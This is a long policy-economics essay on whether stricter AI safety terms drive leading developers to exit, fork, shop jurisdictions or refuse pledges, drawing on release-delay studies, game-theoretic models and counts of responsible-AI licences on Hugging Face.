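# Do Stricter Safety Terms Drive Away the Most Capable AI Developers?

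## What counts as defection, and how would we know that safety terms caused it?

Safety terms are conditions meant to reduce the harm an AI model can do. A licence, contract, voluntary commitment or law may set them, and they can apply to building, releasing or using a model. Critics often object that stricter terms will drive away the most capable developers, who will withhold their models, move abroad, refuse to sign, or take an existing model and carry on under other terms. On this view, the stricter terms will bind only the developers who matter least.

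If stricter safety terms did drive away the most capable developers, the problem would be serious, because few organisations build the strongest models. *Leading AI companies*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, refers to "a handful". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that advanced development and large-scale computing are concentrated in a small number of countries. If the gravest risks come from the most capable models, a rule could cover nine in ten developers and still miss most of the danger.

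Companies make this argument themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the argument, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for advanced AI, modeled on financial supervision, but concedes that uneven adoption would create havens and that strict rules might push work underground.

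In economic terms, a developer stays as long as complying leaves it no worse off than its best alternative. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer has left, and why.

### Where safety terms come from

A licence is the owner's permission to use a model. A responsible-AI licence, for example, forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who alters the model to pass on the same ban. But not every restriction in a licence is a safety term. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as "Open weights (restricted use)", a label that can also cover commercial conditions.

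A supplier that chooses its customers can write conditions into each contract and cut off any customer who breaks them. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), Anthropic judged the cybersecurity risks of its Claude Mythos model too severe for a public release and first shared it with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

The best-known voluntary example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which leading companies promised to set out how they would handle severe risks from their models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, recommends that future UK law align with these commitments.

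Safety terms can also be set by law, most importantly the EU's AI Act, whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and to general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Fines under the Act run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A developer can decline a licence, contract or pledge, but to escape a law it has to change what it sells or where it sells it, or break the law.

Licences matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") others can download, run and alter. Training a model further, merging it with another or compressing it produces a derivative. A base model and all its derivatives form a model lineage. Many open-weight models have a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which sets almost no conditions on use.

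The number of defections we find depends on whether we count a model's variants separately. In its list of models trained with very large amounts of computation, Epoch AI counts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and all its fine-tuned variants as one model. This makes sense for tracking computation, but such a list would omit a variant whose maker had dropped the original safety terms.

### Five forms of defection, and the traces they leave

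Defection here means any action that lets a developer escape safety terms. It takes five forms, some far easier to see than others.

Exit means leaving a market, platform or agreement, or withholding a product from it. It shows up as a gap in release dates. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their release dates in the EU and UK with those in the US. Exit is a matter of degree. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans as a web app 71 days late, but European software developers could build on it from the same day as Americans.

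A company may also not have chosen the gap. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, according to CEPS. Someone who checked only what was on sale in Europe that week would have wrongly counted two exits. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may still cover models a company never releases to the public, so withholding a model does not always free its maker from the rules.

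Forking means starting a separate line of development from existing code or weights, under different terms or control. Sites that host open-weight models usually show which base model an uploader started from and which licence the new version carries, so public forks are easy to count. Private forks can't be counted this way, because a company that downloads a model and alters it for its own use leaves no public record of the changes.

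Jurisdiction shopping is choosing where to register, build or sell in order to fall under weaker rules. Evidence of it can be found in company registers, data centre locations and applications to regulators. It can also happen within a single legal area. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a national authority's supervision, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will pick the ones they think most lenient. Some sandboxes would then be crowded and others empty, although a well-run sandbox would also attract many firms.

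Refusing to sign is the easiest form of defection to observe, because the list of signatories is public. It may also be the least informative, since a company can do everything the signatories do without signing, or sign and do little.

That leaves silent non-compliance, where a developer stays in the market and ignores the terms. Outsiders can detect it only by testing. Открытые системы's *Aithos* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press, describes how the non-profit Aithos ran the largest AI models through simulated situations of doubtful legality and concluded that all of them broke EU rules on AI or data protection to some degree. This is tentative evidence, since it comes from one organisation using its own tool. But if it is even roughly right, the usual picture of defection is inaccurate, because the leading firms are breaking European rules while staying in the European market.

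Close to silent non-compliance lies behaviour that is legal and still defeats the purpose of a rule. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call it "avoision" and sort it by how much of the AI Act a firm escapes:

- It can try to fall outside the Act altogether, for instance by adding a human who approves each output and then arguing that the product is not an autonomous system.
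- It can claim an exemption, such as those for open-source projects or scientific research.
- It can accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties.

Seed producers set a precedent when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms. They used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar crops that fell outside the legal definition. The motive in AI is the cost of compliance. Drawing on earlier estimates, Yew and colleagues put it at up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% on top of development spending. They concede that almost nobody has yet documented avoision of the AI Act in practice.

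### Who are the most capable developers?

The objection is about the strongest developers in particular, so it needs a ranking. Three measures are in common use, and they disagree.

Benchmark results are the most direct measure of capability. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines ten scores into an Intelligence Index, with 20% of the weight on a test of agents doing professional work and only 6% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Different weights could produce a different ranking. The ranking also changes faster than legislatures work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it led every other lab's best model by nearly five points. By mid-July, OpenAI was within one point and Moonshot within three, according to Artificial Analysis.

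Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to produce a model. The largest known training run, by Epoch AI's count, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, but most leading labs don't disclose their figures, so other runs may have been larger. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, so the compute figures for several closed models are partly a measure of benchmark performance. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a data analyst at Epoch said that OpenAI probably thought its very large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

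Counting all of a company's computing capacity changes the ranking again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares five labs by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their capacity in December 2025. OpenAI comes first with about 1.7 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, comes last with about 0.6 million.

A chatbot's share of use depends on whether one counts sessions or users. ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Yet Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported in June that it had lost its majority. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives the figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which seem to measure shares of users rather than sessions.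 On that basis, a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts equally for both.

| Measure | First | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI one point behind, Moonshot three |
| Largest known training run | xAI | Many rivals do not disclose theirs |
| Total computing capacity, December 2025 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, in that order |
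| Share of chatbot users, June 2026 | OpenAI (46%) | Google 28%, Anthropic 10%, everyone else under 5% |

If xAI left a market over a safety term, the market would lose the developer with the largest training run, but few users would be affected. Which measure to use depends on the harm in question. Benchmarks are the better guide for help with weapons or cyberattacks, where what the model can do matters most, while share of use is the better guide for harms that grow with the number of people exposed, such as bad medical advice.

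### Did the safety term cause it?

A developer that leaves after a safety term tightens may have left because of tax, copyright, privacy law, or a commercial limit such as a shortage of chips. GovAI's study found 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and UK, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

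However, that is weak evidence in the Act's favour. Its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers cautioned that enforcement might still create barriers.

Reasons for abandoning an AI system also overlap, and the reasons reported depend on the source. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in 37 of 91 publicly documented cases. They came up in only one of 17 cases that practitioners described in an anonymous survey, and that respondent also selected all five other kinds of reason. The survey is tiny and the public cases come from a database of controversies, so neither figure is a base rate. Still, legal concerns appear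 far more common in the public cases than in the practitioners' accounts.

Stated intentions are even weaker evidence. A company loses almost nothing by threatening to leave, and it gains if the regulator backs down. Companies can also delay products to put pressure on regulators. When Google, Apple and Meta held back AI products from Europe, many European policymakers suspected they were making a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. If the policymakers were right, the safety terms did not make the delays necessary.

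Regulators sometimes back down, which makes the record of exits harder to interpret. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* describes how the EU moved its requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), an analysis by the Spanish think tank Funcas, had warned that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility. Nobody can leave over a duty that has not begun to apply, so an absence of exits in 2026 does not show that the original rules would have been harmless. And if a threat to leave helped bring about the delay, it changed policy without producing an exit that researchers could count.

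A convincing test would compare similar developers, or the same developers in similar markets, where only some face the tighter term, and would observe both groups before and after it takes effect. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (change where the term tightened) − (change where it did not)

Suppose, for illustration, that late or missing releases rise from 5% to 15% in a market with a new safety term, and from 5% to 9% in a market without it. If the two markets would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the term accounts for six of the ten percentage points, because the other four would have come anyway. The comparison fails if companies apply the strict term everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, or if they act before the term begins. With so few leading developers, one company's habits can also change the result substantially. Meta, for example,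 delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, compared with 11% for the four companies together.

The closest thing to such a test so far is GovAI's comparison of the EU and the UK. The same four companies faced broadly similar data protection laws in both places, but they delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, a difference of about fifteen releases. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of what the law required. The EU is also the larger market, which should have made companies less likely to delay or withhold releases there. But the comparison concerns privacy law rather than safety terms, and it has no earlier baseline.

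The AI Act could now help separate the effect of safety rules from that of privacy law. Its powers over general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, and the UK has no equivalent law. For the first five months of that year, GovAI found no publicly released model that was delayed in or withheld from either the EU or the UK. If a gap between the two markets has opened since August, privacy law is unlikely to explain it, because it applied in both places before and after.

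## Are the most capable developers the first to leave or the last?

A developer that cares only about money will stay under a safety term as long as

R(1 − d) − F ≥ A

Here R is the revenue the developer would earn in the regulated market without the term, and d is the share of that revenue it loses because the term delays its products. F is the fixed cost of complying, such as lawyers, tests and paperwork, which doesn't depend on how much the developer sells. A is what it could recover by leaving, for instance from customers who follow it elsewhere. Capability affects the condition for staying only through these four quantities.

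A leading developer with R = 100, A = 40 and F = 8 stays as long as d is at most 0.52. Europeans waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app. If sales were even over a model's life, a delay of that length would cost 19% of the revenue from a model sold for a year, and 39% from one replaced after six months. Both losses are below 52%, so the developer would stay in either case.

A small firm with R = 10 and A = 4 faces the same fixed cost of 8. Even without any delay, it keeps 2 if it complies and gets 4 if it leaves, so it leaves at once. Both firms could recover 40% of their revenue by leaving. The difference comes entirely from the fixed cost, which is 8% of the leader's revenue and 80% of the small firm's. When leaving recovers 40% of revenue, any firm with revenue below about 13 leaves.

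The order reverses if the leader's customers follow it, which raises A to 95, and the small firm is exempt from the fixed cost.

| Developer | R | A | F | Stays while d is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, most customers stay behind | 100 | 40 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Small firm, no exemption | 10 | 4 | 8 | Leaves at once |
| Leader, customers follow | 100 | 95 | 8 | Leaves at once |
| Small firm, exempt | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 |

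The exemption keeps the small firm from leaving but has no effect on the leader, which leaves because A has risen. Even with no compliance costs, a leader with A = 95 would leave if delay caused it a loss of more than 5%.

A lot therefore depends on A, which depends on what the safety term applies to. If a law covers everything sold in a market, a developer can escape it only by giving up that market's customers, wherever it has its offices. If a law covers only models trained in a country, the developer can train elsewhere and keep selling to the same customers, so A is close to R. A is also close to R for a voluntary pledge, since few customers will leave a developer because it didn't sign. A developer that can ignore a law and expects to pay 5 in fines also has an alternative worth 95. The same company might therefore be the last to leave a large market and the first to refuse a pledge.

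Capability affects the other terms too. Better models bring in more revenue, but a leader probably loses more from delay, because its advantage can fade within weeks, as Claude Fable 5's did. A capable developer also doesn't always have a large R. In a market for chatbots, xAI has so few users that its position may be closer to the small firm's.

### Choosing a lenient forum

Economists who study technical standards have formally modeled the idea that stronger players get laxer terms. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) consider a technology owner who must persuade users to adopt the technology and can choose who certifies it. A tougher certifier approves less often, but its approval convinces users more.

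Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model with a user's benefit of

U = a + b + c

The strength of the technology, a, is common knowledge and is lower when rivals are good. Neither the owner nor the users know its hidden quality, b, at first. The owner picks a certifier and a level of concessions, c, such as free patent licences, which reduce its profit. The certifier learns b and decides whether to endorse the technology, and users adopt it if they then expect U to be at least zero. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the owner's profit.

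Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. If a = −2, users must believe that b averages at least 2, so the certifier has to reject the worst fifth of cases. If a = −6, they must believe that b averages at least 6, so the certifier has to reject the worst three-fifths. The stronger owner, with a = −2, can therefore use a more lenient certifier. Suppose also that the owner earns a profit of 10 if users adopt, or 8 if it makes a concession worth 2 to them. The concession raises the weak owner's chance of approval from 40% to 60% and its expected profit from 4 to 4.8. It raises the strong owner's chance from 80% to 100% but leaves its expected profit at 8, so only the weak owner has a reason to concede.

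To test the theory, Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting organisations, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each from 0 to 4 for friendliness to technology owners, with points for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority and being relatively new. They also scored the concessions each organisation demanded. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53. Organisations that required royalty-free licences averaged 0.6 for friendliness, and the rest averaged 1.6.

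This supports the theory only indirectly, because the data describe organisations' rules, not owners' choices. The study also had no direct measure of a technology's strength, so it used the maturity of standards in the technology's field as a proxy. Friendlier organisations did tend to work in more mature fields. Few organisations demanded royalty-free licences, and the sample excluded any that had already failed.

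A typical organisation had about 14 rival forums in its technical sub-field, and the link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where there were fewer. The theory allows for this, because when forums are scarce, a friendly one may have to demand large concessions to make weak technologies credible, while one that favours users may ask for little to attract strong technologies.

The analogy with AI is reasonable for voluntary codes and outside evaluators, since a famous lab needs an evaluator's approval less than a start-up selling to hospitals does. The analogy is much weaker for laws, because a developer doesn't apply to be covered by the AI Act and there are not 14 other markets like the EU. The model also assumes that users want what the certifier protects. If a safety term stops an AI system from helping with cyberattacks, most of the benefit goes to third parties, and some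 customers may find the system less useful. Those customers have little reason to reward the developer for choosing a strict evaluator.

For licences that developers write themselves, the model implies nearly the opposite of the usual claim. Safety terms restrict the user, so the concession is a permissive licence. The developer of the strongest open-weight model can forbid some uses and still attract users, while a challenger has to offer freer terms to win them over. As rivals catch up, a falls for the leader, and its licence should loosen.

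### Agreements that nobody can enforce

A developer that refuses a pledge still benefits if its rivals' restraint prevents a disaster. Countries that share a polluted sea or atmosphere are similarly tempted to leave the restraint to others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

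A paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of Barrett's examples, with ten identical countries. Each country's benefit rises with the total pollution all ten cut, and its cost rises with the square of its own cuts. Acting alone, each cuts 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800. If all ten cooperated, each would cut 400 and get 20,000. But the stable treaty has only three members, which cut 120 each and get 4,600, while the seven outsiders still cut 40 each and get 6,200. A fourth country would get 5,600 if it joined, less than the 6,200 it gets outside, so it stays out.

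The three-member treaty secures only 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. That figure may be too pessimistic for AI, where only a handful of developers build the strongest models. With five players, the same equations still give a three-member treaty, but it secures 45% of the possible gain. The number of members also depends on the assumed costs and benefits. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that full cooperation can be out of reach for just three countries on some problems but possible for 200 on others.

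The ten countries in the example are identical, so it can't show whether the strongest would join the treaty or stay out. It does show why a country can benefit from staying out even if it wants the treaty to succeed. That incentive changes if a treaty takes effect only once enough parties have joined, or if a government can compel companies to take part.

Long lists of signatories may not be evidence against this theory. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less can keep its count low by playing easier music, and states can keep compliance high by signing treaties that ask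 for little.

They define the depth of a treaty as how far it moves its parties from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties are more tempting to break, so they need heavier punishment. In their example of two states with tariffs of 100%, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each state would answer a violation with two periods of high tariffs. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. As real-world evidence, they cite trade in the 1990s, when governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and also made it much harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation.

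We can't learn much from which AI developers sign up to safety terms until we know what the terms require. If every leading developer signs a pledge to keep doing what it already does, that isn't evidence that developers will stay under strict terms. If some refuse a demanding pledge, the reason may be that refusing carries no penalty, and they might comply if the same terms were law.

### When safety is affordable

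Competition can also make a developer abandon precautions it would prefer to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

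When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth roughly s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team holds back as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is at least e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 reduces the chance to 20%.

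In this version, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams. With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Oddly, the chance for two teams would be lower, at 50%, if they knew nobody's capability, not even their own. These numbers depend on how one measures capability and are not forecasts, but they are a reason to watch the gap between developers as well as their ranking.

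Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety rules in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose two teams have full enmity and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If a rule forces full safety on both, the leader still wins, and now succeeds for certain instead of one time in five, so it should welcome the rule. If the rule binds only the leader, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the leader has a reason to escape the rule. Yet the chance of disaster falls from 80% without the rule to about 20%, because the second team no longer has to take such large risks to win. This result depends on there being only two teams, since two unregulated teams close behind the leader would race each other. Still, a rule that drives the leader to defect can also reduce the danger if the leader obeys it.

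A leading developer can also respond to a rule by staying and passing the safety work to another firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use. The developer invests in safety first, the specialist adds more, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

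In a numerical example from Laufer and colleagues, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. The regulator then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 in any case, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety drops to 0.49. If the two firms split revenue evenly, the developer's profit rises from 0.19 to about 0.25 and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, so the less powerful firm is the one brought close to leaving. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire in this way however the firms split the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it.

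Stricter rules on both firms work better. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and, with an even split, each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may be one reason some companies ask for it. However, the model leaves out other markets, so a firm that abstains gets nothing and A is effectively zero. A developer with a good alternative abroad might still leave, even if the rule raised its profits at home.

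### The argument in politics

OpenAI gave its warning about "regulatory arbitrage" in March 2025, when the US government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In effect, OpenAI was claiming that A is high in the condition for staying. In the same consultation, Anthropic warned that a shortage of energy might force US developers to move overseas. OpenAI later told the British government that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. So by the companies' own account, safety rules are only one of several things that could make them move.

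In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri responds to the wider case for deregulation. Abiri argues that this case holds only if a lead gained by dropping rules lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and getting ahead without them makes a country safer.

Abiri notes that the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one in a public chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is a good reason to doubt that a country can gain lasting dominance through lax rules, but it is less reassuring about individual companies. If a lead lasts only a few months, a three-month delay could use up most of it, and the leader has more reason to avoid the rule that causes the delay.

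The second assumption bears most directly on who leaves, since it concerns d and F. Abiri's evidence comes largely from other industries. The median time for US regulators to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms, and a British sandbox for financial products cut authorisation times by 40%. These examples show that a regulator can become faster without giving up its checks, but not that adding a new check costs little. Abiri accepts that bad rules can do real damage, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, whose costs fell hardest on small banks.

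A developer that leaves one country to avoid its rules may well face rules elsewhere. In China, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed its security, although later Chinese models often cleared the process within weeks. Developers therefore gain less by leaving than warnings about their departure imply, but they could still move to a smaller country that tries to attract AI companies with lax rules.

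### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories disagree about who will defect, and each would be in trouble if developers behaved in certain ways.

| Theory | Who defects, and when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| High fixed costs | Small developers, when a law covers a large market and exempts nobody | Leaders leave such a market and small firms stay |
| Good alternatives | Leaders, when they can keep their customers after defecting | Leaders keep to costly terms that they could drop without losing customers |
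| Lerner and Tirole | Strong developers pick lenient evaluators, but restrict their own users more | Open-weight leaders use the freest licences while far ahead, and challengers use strict ones |
| Downs and colleagues | Few developers under shallow terms, more under deep terms without penalties | A pledge without penalties changes what developers do and keeps them all |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Leaders, when rivals close in | Developers drop precautions just as often when their lead is wide |
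| Laufer and colleagues | Nobody needs to leave; leaders cut safety work if rules bind only their customers | Leaders invest just as much in safety under such rules |

The first two rows can be tested on a single company. If fixed costs matter most, a leading developer should accept both voluntary codes and binding laws, because it can easily afford the paperwork. If alternatives matter most, it should reject a demanding code when it can do so without consequence, but keep selling in the same market under an equally demanding law.

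## How many AI models carry safety terms, and do the terms survive reuse?

Open-weight models provide the largest public record of whether people keep or drop safety terms. Researchers have used licence labels on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models, to count the models with safety terms and trace those terms from base models to derivatives and finished software.

### How a responsible-AI licence works

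The bans in responsible-AI licences overlap a good deal. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, sorted 77 clauses from seven such licences into 22 distinct bans. Nearly all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most protect privacy. Fewer restrict medical or military uses. Some bans are quite specific; the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

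All seven licences also required people to pass on the bans, since otherwise a ban would bind only the first person to download the model. This requirement is similar to the copyleft rule in some free software licences, which requires anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms.

A user who breaks the terms can lose the right to use the model. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, lets Meta terminate the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. A user who kept copying it would infringe Meta's copyright, if copyright covers model weights at all.

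Llama 2's licence also requires anyone with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, which restricts large rivals rather than harmful uses. A developer may therefore avoid Llama 2 for reasons other than its list of forbidden uses.

Researchers first proposed such licences in 2018. Developers who couldn't afford a custom agreement often had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it. The licences became common only after 2022, when the BigScience research project released BLOOM under one and the makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did the same. Llama 2 and Falcon, another language model, followed in 2023 with overlapping lists of banned uses.

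McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen licences with safety terms. One said they wanted to release their work openly but worried about how people would use it. Safety terms may make release possible for developers like this, so there might be fewer open models without the terms. But the interviews don't show why other developers rejected safety terms, because all four interviewees had chosen them.

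Even developers who want safety terms seem to settle for a standard list. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, describes a website that generates these licences, with ten compulsory bans and fifteen optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months, and no optional ban appeared in more than a quarter of them.

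### How many models have these terms

Responsible-AI licences spread quickly at first, rising from almost nothing to over 20% of licensed models on Hugging Face in the 18 months after mid-2022. By January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted about 41,700 repositories with such a licence, or 24% of those that stated any licence. (A repository is the page and files for one uploaded model.) Another 3,566 had the Llama 2 licence, which they counted separately although it also forbids harmful uses.

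The share of licensed models with responsible-AI licences has since fallen, even though the number of such models has kept growing. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues found these licences on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 79,000. That was nearly twice as many as in January 2024, but the total number of licensed models had almost quadrupled. Most uploads state no licence, so responsible-AI licences covered fewer than 5% of all 1.7 million models on the site.

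*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher share for April 2025, with AI-specific licences covering 19.0% of licensed models. The figure is probably higher because this category includes more of the licences that companies write for their own models. If so, a fair comparison would also count Llama 2 in January 2024, which raises the earlier share to 26%. The share therefore appears to have fallen under either definition.

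The share of models with safety terms can fall even if no developer abandons those terms. Derivatives usually keep the licence of the model they came from, so the share depends heavily on which base models people build on. In January 2024, image generators were the most common type of model under responsible-AI licences because of Stable Diffusion. If hobbyists switch from Stable Diffusion to adapting a language model with an Apache 2.0 licence, the share will fall.

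Counting repositories also gives an unused variant the same weight as a model with millions of users. In January 2024, responsible-AI licences were the second most common type by number of repositories but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly. They examined licences and other details for 2,875 popular models that account for about half of all downloads. Models whose licence included an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) received 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025.

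Elsewhere in the paper, Longpre and colleagues describe the opposite trend. They write in a chart caption that licences with use policies have mainly replaced open ones, and in their discussion that use-condition licences have increased. Both statements could be true if the comparison starts in 2020, when such licences barely existed. They may also have meant "gating", which requires users to accept conditions before downloading a model and did become more common. But their table is the better guide for recent years, and it shows that the share of downloads with a use policy fell by a third after 2023, while the share for open licences barely changed, from 54.1% to 55.1% in 2025.

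In a later study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked only at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences and 21.2% had a use policy. The 21.2% does not count Qwen models, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the models' descriptions) mention it. Counting Qwen would raise the share with a use policy to about 40%.

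| Count | What it covers | With safety terms | With open licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, January 2024 | 174,163 licensed repositories | 24.0%, or 26% with Llama 2 | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) |
| Jewitt and colleagues, April 2025 | 605,367 licensed models | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Almost 650,000 licensed models | 12.1% | 61.5% (includes copyleft) |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2025 | Downloads of popular models | 9.7% | 55.1% |
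| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2%, or 40% with Qwen | 61.4% |

The rows don't form a single trend. The 21.2% for January 2026 is more than twice the 9.7% for 2025, but Chae and colleagues weighted their 500 models equally, while Longpre and colleagues gave more weight to models with more downloads. Each team also decided for itself what counts as a use policy. The figures suggest that roughly a tenth to a quarter of licensed or popular open models have carried explicit safety terms since 2024, and that open licences have been far more common throughout.

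These counts are weak evidence about the most capable developers. The median model downloaded in 2025 had about 400 million parameters, according to Longpre and colleagues, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. Small models that sort text or recognise images can be extremely popular but far from the frontier.

Chae and colleagues also counted words related to safety and governance in each model's documentation. They found no meaningful link between this count and the model's downloads, which explained less than 1% of the variation. The count depended mainly on who had made the model, and Meta's and Google's model cards contained many more such words than Qwen's. This suggests that popularity doesn't lead developers to write more or less about safety. But a developer can write a lot about safety and restrict nothing, so the result is weak evidence about whether strong developers avoid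 safety terms.

### What happens when people build on a model

Most derivative models keep their parent's licence label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compares licences across 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative. The label changed in about 48,000 of those links, or 15%.

Laufer and colleagues took the 20 most common licences and checked, for each pair, which direction of change was more common. They then looked for the ordering of all 20 in which changes most consistently ran from earlier licences to later ones. If people changed licences at random, even the best ordering would fit only about half of the changes, but the one they found fits 84%. Google's licence for its Gemma models comes first, followed by two Llama licences, and the licences at the end are mostly permissive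 or copyleft. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

The ordering is only roughly a scale of strictness, so the 84% isn't the share of changes that removed restrictions. MIT comes before BLOOM's licence, and one responsible-AI licence comes after Apache 2.0, so some changes that fit the ordering added restrictions. Others dropped a ban on commercial use, which isn't a safety term. The overall drift is clearly towards fewer restrictions, but we can't measure the loss of safety terms precisely.

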